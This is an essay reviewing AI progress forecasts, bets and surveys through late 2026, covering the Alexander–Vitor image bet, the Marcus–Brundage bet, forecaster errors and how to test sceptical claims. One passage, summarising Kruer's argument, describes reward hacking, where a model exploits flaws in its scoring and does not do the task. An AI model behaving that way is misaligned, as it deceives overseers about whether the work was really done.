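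OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that turned written descriptions into pictures. It was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts as a description specifies. If you asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such mistakes to disappear with "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that solving the problem seemed "AI-complete" to him, meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence.

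They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D image
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

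On 1 June 2025 the best image model available would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if at least three of the five scenes had a picture that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tried the prompts on Imagen, an unreleased Google model that would not generate people, so he asked for robots instead. He judged that it had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts, counting a robot in a little hat as a farmer. His readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to assess AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat, but only five accepted the best llama, because the bell looked more like a globe on the animal's rump. None thought the robot looked like a farmer.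 Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reports how newer models did. In January 2024, Surge AI judged that DALL-E 3 got two of the five scenes right, the cat and the farmer. Prediction market users had put the chance of a win by then at 62%, and some were furious. In December 2024, by Alexander's own scoring, a newer version of Imagen got three right. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five correctly on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

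Vitor was wrong that these pictures would need something close to general intelligence. Alexander was wrong too, since his "a few months" turned out to be two and a half years, even by his own scoring. The Imagen episode is also a reason to be careful about scoring, because Alexander, who had money on the result, marked more generously than people who had none, even though the terms were unusually clear.

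### Whether GPT-4o had mastered composition

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but called it stupid, because developers can train a model to handle any known set of prompts. Alexander had said the bet was about whether AI would "master" composition, and Marcus argued that five correct pictures could not show that. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it got something wrong in all four attempts. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

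Marcus was right about "master". His suspicion that the model had simply learned the published prompts is weaker, because they had been public since June 2022 and new models kept failing them for more than two years. He also reported that GPT-4o got a scene right that was not among the five, a scientist at a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. The model had evidently acquired some skill that carried over to new scenes, though it failed to draw a bear with three heads.

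Alexander had found the same limit. His post ends with a crowded prompt that GPT-4o got slightly wrong, involving a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven with a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, and thought a model would do better if it could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because the model has the prompt available throughout. But the comparison makes the disagreement testable. If he is right, models should handle more and more details, and people will need longer and stranger prompts to make them fail.

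### Marcus's lists of failures

Alexander had made the bet partly because of the results he got when he retested Marcus's published examples. In January 2020 Marcus listed questions that GPT-2 got wrong. It answered that two trophies plus one more made five, and that someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos would speak fluent Creole. That August he and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. When asked how to get a dining table through a doorway that was too narrow, GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

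In June 2022 Astral Codex Ten reported how an improved version of GPT-3 did on a selection from both lists.

| List | Prompts retested | Now correct, by Alexander's marking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 failures, January 2020 | 9 | 5 to 7 |
| GPT-3 failures, August 2020 | 6 | 4.5 |

The model now suggested taking the legs off the table. For each question on the first list, Alexander also tried a similar one, in case OpenAI had corrected the published examples by hand, and found no sign that it had. Some of the remaining errors were debatable. Marcus had counted it as a mistake when GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", but Alexander pointed out that an American would hardly boast of speaking fluent English.

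These lists were small, and Alexander marked the results himself. Davis's objection that retesting old failures can reveal only improvement also applies. Marcus replied at the time that it mattered whether the general kind of failure persisted, not whether a model still failed on "the specific strings". That is reasonable, but it means that nine examples can't establish either that a model has an ability or that the ability is out of reach. Alexander wrote that Marcus might still be right that GPT models lacked something essential, but that none of the published examples had identified it.

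### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. This bet was much harder to win with a few prepared examples. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

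The table gives the tasks in shortened form, with an assessment based on the results described in earlier sections.

| Task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Open |
| Write newspaper-quality biographies and obituaries without inventing anything | Doubtful, because models still make up facts about obscure subjects |
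| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close, after GPT-6 Astra's results on secret games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Doubtful, for the same reason as biographies |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Open |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Open |
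| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, after the 3-SAT algorithm |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close, after the Riemann proof in Lean |

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote on 2 September that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, and his count came before all three results the table relies on, but none of them clearly meets the terms. Astra's games were small and made for testing, while the task covers almost any video game. The proof task involves translating 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without failure, whereas Alpöge and Claude produced a new proof directly in Lean. Judges would also have to decide whether an algorithm counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery. A fair count is therefore that AI has certainly solved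 none of the tasks but may have solved two or three.

The rules are more favorable to Brundage than that count suggests. A panel will decide whether the tasks are technically feasible at a modest cost, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each. A task can therefore count even if nobody has attempted it. But Brundage can miss only two tasks. If AI writes neither great books nor great screenplays, it must be able to do everything else on the list for him to win, including the two tasks on which a single invented fact means failure.

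People with no stake in the bet have favoured Marcus. On Metaculus, a site that scores its users' forecasts, 54 forecasters at one point gave him an 83% chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Metaculus users also gave AI a 99% chance of passing a test like the one on novels before 2030, and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary proofs by then. They evidently thought AI could do these tasks, but probably not by the bet's deadline.

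### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus also publishes predictions for the year ahead. At the end of 2025 he reported that sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions had come true, a score that is impressive only if the predictions could easily have failed.

Many dated forecasts were almost certain to come true. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus was highly confident that copyright lawsuits would continue, that AI's use of electricity would rise, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. Hardly anyone expected otherwise. In three more of his seventeen high-confidence predictions, he wrote that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would each "continue to haunt" generative AI. He named no error rate, so a handful of mistakes anywhere would have been enough to confirm these predictions.

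Other predictions were a little bolder. He said that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025, which contradicted Musk but few researchers. He also said that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet, but he added that he wouldn't be shocked if the number were zero, so the limit of four left plenty of room for error. His boldest prediction was probably that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but far from reliable outside narrow uses. AI companies were promising the opposite, but he was largely right.

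None of the seventeen predictions was that AI would become able to do something new, so the list did not cover the gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad that July. The score also excluded eight predictions he had made with medium or low confidence. One was that the valuations of AI companies might start to fall in 2025, but by December he was writing that they might rise further first.

His review of 2024, in the same post, is less convincing. He judged all seven of his main predictions for that year to be about right, with a possible exception for o3, and wrote that the field still consisted of "GPT-4 level models with incremental changes". But o1-preview's large improvement on the block problems that year was not incremental. He was right that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024, when many people expected it, and he admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who kept giving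 OpenAI money.

### What the forecasters expected

The results of individual bets and lists depend heavily on who chose the questions. Organised forecasts are better evidence, because many people answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes.

Planned Obsolescence describes a 2021 contest in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, to predict AI progress. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high school students. The superforecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On the MMLU benchmark, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. After he adjusted, his forecasts for 2023 were close to the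 results.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
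| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, since the same advances lie behind all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about one in 500. The forecasters were less wrong than those odds make them look, but they all erred in the same direction. General caution about technology doesn't explain this, because the same people expected too much of green technology. Specialists thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

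Across all the tournament's short-term questions combined, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. This is another reason to be cautious about Marcus's sixteen out of seventeen, since most of his predictions were also of no change.

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and she repeated the survey with 738 researchers in the summer of 2022. Alexander graded both surveys in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 group did very well, with six milestones arriving earlier than expected and six later. Of the 2022 milestones, nine arrived earlier than expected and none later. ChatGPT met five of them within about three months of the survey, though the researchers had expected these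 to take four to ten years.

The figure of nine to none overstates the bias, because the earliest date in the 2022 answers was 2024 and no milestone could yet be late in 2023. The size of the errors is better evidence of bias. In eight of the nine cases, the researchers had put the chance of the milestone arriving so soon below 10%. They also gave future dates for three things AI had already done, including winning at poker, which they expected in 2027 but which had happened in 2019.

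Alexander suspected that many of the researchers were choosing a delay that sounded sensible instead of working out a date. In 2016 they expected machines to do every task better than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation instead, they said 2138. By the autumn of 2023 researchers had seen ChatGPT, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 of them gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

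### Wrong by decades about mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. AI was doing so by 2026. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in late 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey.

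People who followed the subject closely were surprised. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that general intelligence might arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance of a Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. The score was 94% by September. Todd adds that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict such progress, in July 2025, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

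A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. He advised against being sure of such things any more.

Forecasts about software were also too low. METR measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate on it drops below 80%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters surveyed in spring 2026 expected this task length to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. According to Todd, a model had already passed three hours that April.

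### Forecasts that were too high

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He didn't specify a test, but AI would probably have failed any fair one. The best agent of late 2025 still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Musk's forecast has to count as wrong if we count researchers as wrong for saying that a theorem would take until 2037.

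Musk has had several chances to back his forecasts with money. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged an earlier forecast about general intelligence. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's 2024 forecast, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not reply to Marcus's offer. On 31 August 2026, he forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

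Other optimists have missed dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September. Only one came true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site counts Musk's prediction as missed, along with Hinton's about radiologists, OpenAI's Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

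Todd judges the companies' leaders less harshly, finding them only slightly too optimistic. He says it would have worked well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The two verdicts differ partly because the site marks each forecast as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true a few months late scores the same as one that is wrong by decades. The site also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful. Five results are too few to say much about optimists in general.

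Sceptics have made bad forecasts about business too. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" that was turning to AI because it had no other way to grow. Luu checked this against Meta's accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and found that revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also beat revenue expectations. Superforecasters expected their combined revenue to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July.

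The forecasts that were too low were mostly about tasks with checkable answers, such as exam questions, programs and proofs, while those that were too high were mostly about replacing whole occupations or matching everything a person can do. Progress in physical skills has also been slower than expected. In 2016, researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but in 2023 none could. Forecasters were more accurate about the economy as a whole. Todd and most others expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and he finds little so far.

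The errors also differed in size. The researchers' median forecast for a famous mathematical problem was 28 years too late, while Musk's forecast is so far less than a year overdue. The comparison is too favorable to Musk, because the mathematical problem has been solved, while nobody knows how late his prediction will turn out to be. His new forecast comes due at the end of 2027, as do Marcus's bet against Brundage and Marcus's prediction that it will still be easy to get image models to make mistakes.

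## Why the broad claims failed and how to judge today's

Most of the failed claims began with a real result. GPT-3 got nearly all its block problems wrong, and GPT-4 struggled when researchers changed the rules of a familiar task. People made the same few mistakes when they generalized from such results to what language models could ever do.

### From one failure to "never"

The most common mistake is to infer a permanent limit from one model's failure, as people did when they concluded that language models can't plan because GPT-3 produced only 3 correct plans out of 500. Bowman explains that old failures are a poor guide because developers try to preserve each model's successes in the next one, but not its failures. Later models can therefore usually do what earlier ones could, and often succeed where they failed. BERT, a 2018 model that researchers went on studying for years, scored slightly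 below chance on one test of common sense. DeBERTa, a newer model they could have used instead with little extra work, scored 96% on the same test.

Another mistake is to treat an ability as all or nothing. Apple's researchers suspected that models misled by an irrelevant detail in a math problem about kiwis were incapable of genuine logical reasoning, but the best of those models did well on problems with new numbers and on longer problems. A model may rely on memory for some parts of a task and reason through others.

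Sceptics also inferred what a model can learn from what its training rewards. The "stochastic parrots" paper held that a system trained to predict text has no model of the world, yet a network trained only to predict Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board. A training objective defines success without specifying what a network must develop to achieve it. Even specialists misjudged what training could produce. In a comment under Aaronson's 2023 post, Misha Belkin recalled that in 2010 he and others thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it suggested the kind of progress seen since "should have been impossible" for the foreseeable future.

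Claims also failed because people ignored changes in training and tools. A 1969 result about the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer, shows how a correct proof can mislead in this way. A perceptron with two inputs, each 1 (on) or 0 (off), multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that it cannot learn to answer yes when exactly one input is on and no otherwise. Answering yes when either input is on alone requires w₁ > t and w₂ > t. Answering no when both are off requires t ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both are on.

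The proof still holds, but it covers only one layer. A network with a second layer can have one unit that detects "at least one" and another that detects "both", and answer yes when only the first is active. LeCun's argument that long answers are doomed has a similar weakness, because it holds for a model that never corrects an error, and reinforcement learning has produced models that correct their errors.

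The last mistake is to revise a claim's meaning after the result. LeCun's claim that language models can't plan their answers seemed to cover chatbots in general, but by 2026 he was applying such claims only to "pure" language models. The Riemann proof prompted a more open revision. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, propose defining a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, a definition that seventeen million lines of Lean would not meet. They have a good point about what mathematicians want from a proof, but a new definition can't make an old prediction correct, because anyone who said in 2023 that AI would never prove the hypothesis surely meant "prove" in its usual sense.

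Several of these mistakes are easier to make if "nothing much will change" seems like the cautious guess. In 2009 Aaronson said that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years, and he believed he was being as uncertain as possible. By 2023 he thought his error had been to place the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. Someone who doesn't know how fast a technology will develop has no more reason to expect it to stand still than to expect a breakthrough.

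### In defence of the sceptics

The sceptics were often answering claims at least as bad as their own. Bowman cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity, which he says severely overstated what the system could do. According to Marcus, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in summer 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. Epoch AI's tests of much newer models on ordinary office work show that this was far from true.

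Other people also stretched the sceptics' arguments. Bowman found papers that cited Bender and Koller's octopus argument as if it were a finding about how particular models behave. One cited it as a reason to adopt a new training technique that still trained the model on text alone, which couldn't have helped if Bender and Koller were right.

The critics' tests were useful even when their conclusions were wrong. Kambhampati's renamed block problems provide much of the evidence that later models can plan, and Chollet's contest gave developers a reason to build systems that adapt to new puzzles. It is hard to tell how much of the later progress came from such tests, but developers can't easily fix a failure that nobody has described. Some narrow claims also held. Models still make things up, still need someone to check important work, and can't learn to control a robot skilfully from text alone.

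*Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a 2024 Portside article, was written by a journalist who had covered AI for six years and found the sceptics thoughtful. But experts had also told the journalist that deep learning could never be used for programming, which was already one of its best uses. The article concluded that both sides were "wildly overconfident" and that sceptics should doubt their own scepticism more, advice that has aged better than most of the claims it addressed.

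### The harm in understating what AI can do

Bowman argues that underestimating a technology is no safer than exaggerating it, partly because critics who do it lose the trust they need. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. A researcher tells the manager that the model doesn't understand language, but the manager can see that it sorts applications quickly and usually sensibly. If the researcher then warns, correctly, that the model ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the manager has less reason to listen.

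Understatement also leaves people unprepared. Bowman quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared worrying about powerful AI to worrying about "overpopulation on mars". Bowman argues that researchers need an accurate account of what current systems can do, whether or not the worst fears are justified. If the fears are justified, researchers should be working on safety and regulation. If not, they should correct the misunderstanding and free the money for something else.

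He argues this in general terms, without measuring the harm. The European Union's AI Act is a documented example of an assumption about ability leaving a gap in a law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants faced strict rules and a spam filter faced hardly any. The proposal had no separate rules for a model that could do both jobs and thousands of others. Legislators began to fill the gap during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the problem urgent. The final law, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models.

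The Commission assumed that each AI system has a limited job. This assumption was common at the time and didn't come from any particular sceptic, but the technology changed before the law was finished. A safety plan can fail in the same way. If a company decides not to monitor a model for some dangerous behaviour because the model can't plan well enough, the next model may make that decision unsafe, so the company has to test each new model's planning again.

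When companies set budgets, the opposite error, expecting abilities too soon, is the bigger risk. Marcus quotes a post that puts OpenAI's agreements to buy computing power at $750 billion through 2030. Spending that much makes sense only if AI becomes extremely useful fairly soon, so a forecast that is right about an ability but expects it five years too early could still ruin a company.

### Five questions for any claim

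An argument for a lasting limit needs either a trend that has persisted across several generations of models or a theorem whose assumptions fit real ones. A few puzzles that today's models fail aren't enough. The argument must also be consistent with what models already do well and explain why the limit would survive serious attempts to remove it. LeCun's argument about compounding errors met none of these requirements. The claim that text can't teach a robot to surf meets them much better, because text leaves out information about forces and movement that even a larger model couldn't recover from it.

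Claims of success need just as much detail. The table applies five questions to an invented claim, that AI can't prepare tax returns.

| Question | A usable answer |
|---|---|
| Which system? | Any model on public sale by the date below |
| With which tools and how much help? | Web search and a spreadsheet, one attempt, no human corrections |
| On what task? | 100 real returns for people with more than one source of income |
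| By what date? | 30 June 2027 |
| What result would refute it? | No more serious errors than qualified accountants make on the same returns |

People most often leave out what help the model had. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He was right, because a model that solves 90% of the open problems it tries is very different from one that solves 1%, even if both produce the same list of solutions.

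The task also needs a careful description, even in mathematics. Gowers considered the idea that AI is especially good at finding counterexamples, but found it hard to define a counterexample. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point is the sum of three primes. His result can also be described as a counterexample to the claim that every number N has a larger odd number that is not the sum of three primes, yet mathematicians would call it a theorem. A claim that AI "only finds counterexamples" could therefore be true or false depending on how someone phrases the result.

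Gowers was also unusually clear about the date of his claims. He began his August post by saying that it would soon be interesting mainly as a record of how things stood early that month. The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further by publishing a yearly scorecard of his dated predictions.

A few more words could have saved some of the failed claims. In 2023 Marcus wrote that language models never learn a method of multiplication that works for every number, and that "on their own" they remain stuck. Later models that write out their steps refuted this. He could have written instead:

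*Before the end of 2025, no general-purpose chatbot on public sale will get 90% of five-digit by five-digit multiplications right if it has to answer at once, without a calculator or written steps. A score of 90% on 1,000 new problems would prove me wrong.*

That narrower claim would have held, since the leading models were still failing such problems in 2026. It excludes models built only for arithmetic and includes the condition that turned out to matter most, whether the model can write out its work. The original was interesting because it claimed more than the evidence could support, while the narrower version is much less exciting and gives no reason to think that language models are a dead end.

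### Does AI succeed only where a computer can check the answer?

This is probably the most important sceptical claim of late 2026. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. Lean can check a proof, but nothing comparable can check a business strategy or a diagnosis. He quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract.

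Kruer (2026) argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that training can teach a model almost any specific task that has clear levels of success, but if the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Kruer thinks the only way to prevent this is for experts to specify exactly what counts as success, which is difficult and expensive. By his account, a typical project to design a computer processor has about three engineers who specify and test the design for every one who creates it. A famous theorem needs almost none of this work, because its statement is already an exact specification that mathematicians have examined for decades. He therefore considers the Navier–Stokes proof the best possible case for AI and a poor guide to how it will perform on other tasks.

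The word "only" is too strong, though. No program can check whether a conversation is helpful, but conversation made ChatGPT popular. Human judges, not a proof checker, graded the gold-medal solutions at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. *AI came for work that is easy to grade* (Neely, 2026) also cites some evidence from the job market, in a study of 1.4 million freelance job posts. In the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for manual skills. Code is easy to test automatically, but most writing isn't. The fall shows that clients wanted fewer freelancers, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote as well as the people it replaced.

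Neely's essay summarises an argument by Robert Peake, a software engineer and poet, that may explain why writing was affected too. Peake considers both whether a computer can check the work and whether people agree on what good work looks like. People may agree fairly well about a product description even though no program can grade it, but they agree much less about a poem, beyond whether it follows the rules of its form.

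The evidence also exaggerates the pattern, because people measure AI mostly where measuring is easy. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are simple to grade, so successes and failures at other work can go unrecorded. Automatic checking also doesn't explain all the differences between models. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but not in software engineering, although computers can check much of the work in both.

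Epoch's office tasks, which people grade, allow a more direct test. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Fable improved a good deal between them and Astra did not. That would mean a model can improve quickly at work that no program can check, but doesn't always. The claim that AI succeeds only at checkable work is refuted. The weaker claim that AI is much more reliable at checkable work still stands, and Hong's finding that no model met the employee standard on any task supports it. If a model met that standard on most of Epoch's tasks without a person correcting it, that would be good evidence against the weaker claim too.

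### Does it lack the creative leap?

In December 2023 Aaronson described colleagues who thought language models might automate most office work but would never have ideas that were "fundamentally new rather than throwing the old ideas into a statistical blender". He didn't know whether they were right. People who make a version of this claim in 2026 usually accept that AI can solve very hard problems, but deny that it can produce important ideas or choose what to work on.

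*AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) distinguishes solving puzzles from generating ideas. Almost five thousand mathematicians, including 25 Fields Medal winners, had signed a declaration that solving problems is only a means to understanding. To show why new ideas are hard to judge, Goedecke invents the "Goedecke set", the numbers whose digits add up to a prime, such as 12 (1 + 2 = 3). The concept is new and clear, but nobody has any reason to care about it. Mathematicians may need decades to discover which concepts are worth having.

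This makes the claim about creative leaps very hard to refute quickly. Even if a model produced a great concept this autumn, mathematicians might not recognise it until the 2030s. No one has refuted the claim yet, but the lack of a recognised example is weak evidence for it, because models have been able to solve such problems for only a few months.

Mark Srednicki, who commented on Aaronson's 2023 post, proposed a test that could give an earlier answer. The prime number theorem says that there are roughly n/ln(n) primes up to n. Mathematicians first proved it in 1896 using methods based on complex numbers, and nobody found an "elementary" proof, which avoids those methods, until the late 1940s. Srednicki would be impressed by an AI that found this proof from the elementary facts alone. His test is specific, but today's models have probably seen the proof in their training data. A fair version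 would need a model trained only on text from before the proof's discovery, which would give it far less to learn from.

Research judgement, the ability to choose good questions and notice when an approach is failing, is easier to test. *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) says that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) emphasises that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. This is true, but a doctoral student usually gets a problem and a reading list too. For the 3-SAT algorithm, Claude found the strategy by itself after people chose the question.

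Specialists may also be less necessary than these descriptions suggest. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old high school student solved several open problems in combinatorics using an AI system she ran from her laptop. She had to set the system up, but evidently no professional mathematician had to direct it.

In August, Gowers reasoned that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced far more results. Two months later, OpenAI released 706 results at once. That weakens his argument, but it doesn't show that the models have good judgement, because OpenAI didn't say how many attempts had failed. The best current evidence that their judgement is poor comes from Epoch's tests, in which models planning research reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts.

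A good experiment would give models and experienced researchers the same budget and let each group choose its own questions. Other experts would rate the results a year later without knowing who had produced them. Until someone runs it, the claim that AI has worse research judgement than good researchers still stands for open-ended work, but the claim that it has none is already hard to reconcile with the 3-SAT result.

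### Musk's forecast for the end of 2027

In a post that Marcus reproduces, Elon Musk forecast on 31 August 2026 that AI would be "superhuman" at "anything digital" by the end of 2027, excluding only work on physical things. The forecast has a clear deadline, and a single digital task that people still do better would refute it. But Musk didn't specify which people AI would have to beat, and beating the average lawyer is much easier than beating the best.

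Others have already softened Musk's prediction. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) reported that AI would match or exceed people in "nearly all" kinds of digital work, although Musk had written "anything" and "superhuman". Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) reported that by late September Musk himself was giving the end of 2027 or 2028 as the date for AI to outperform people in all fields. If AI falls short in January 2028, how people judge the prediction will depend on which version they remember.

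A forecast that AI will be superhuman at "anything" digital fails if AI falls short at even one kind of work. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of digital work, and AI has a 99.9% chance of becoming superhuman at each by the deadline. If these chances were independent, the chance of succeeding at all of them would be only 37%. They aren't independent, since one advance can help with many tasks, but the whole forecast could still easily fail even if success at each task is very likely.

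The best evidence for Musk is how quickly AI has improved. Forecasters expected a famous mathematical problem to take decades longer to solve than it did, and Fable's gain on Epoch's tasks came within about a month. The evidence against him is that the best models still fail at ordinary work. Marcus adds that people can usually avoid making things up, and that the best writers can produce prize-winning novels. He also cites disappointing figures for American productivity, but this evidence is weaker because businesses can take years to adopt a tool that already works.

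In April 2024 Musk justified an earlier, failed forecast by pointing to the rapid growth in computing hardware. Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, explains why such trends can mislead. People first used steam power widely in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. Over the next two centuries it drove factories, trains, ocean-going ships and electrical generators. Around 1900 it stopped being the best answer to new problems, because it was a poor fit for cars and the wrong technology for aeroplanes. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning may reach a similar point, though he says nobody knows when.

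His history counts just as much against sceptics. From 1712 until an improvement in 1769, steam engines were good for little more than pumping. Someone who said in 1760 that steam could never drive a factory would have been right about every engine then in existence but wrong about later ones. People kept finding new uses for steam for nearly two hundred years, so the comparison also can't settle a forecast for 2027.

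Musk's forecast, as worded, will probably fail, because it allows no exceptions and the best systems still fall short at work that a competent employee does every week. A more modest forecast, that AI will outperform the typical professional at most digital tasks by the end of 2027, is much harder to dismiss. To test it, someone would have to choose the tasks and the professionals now, before anyone knows which tasks will be hard for the models of 2027.
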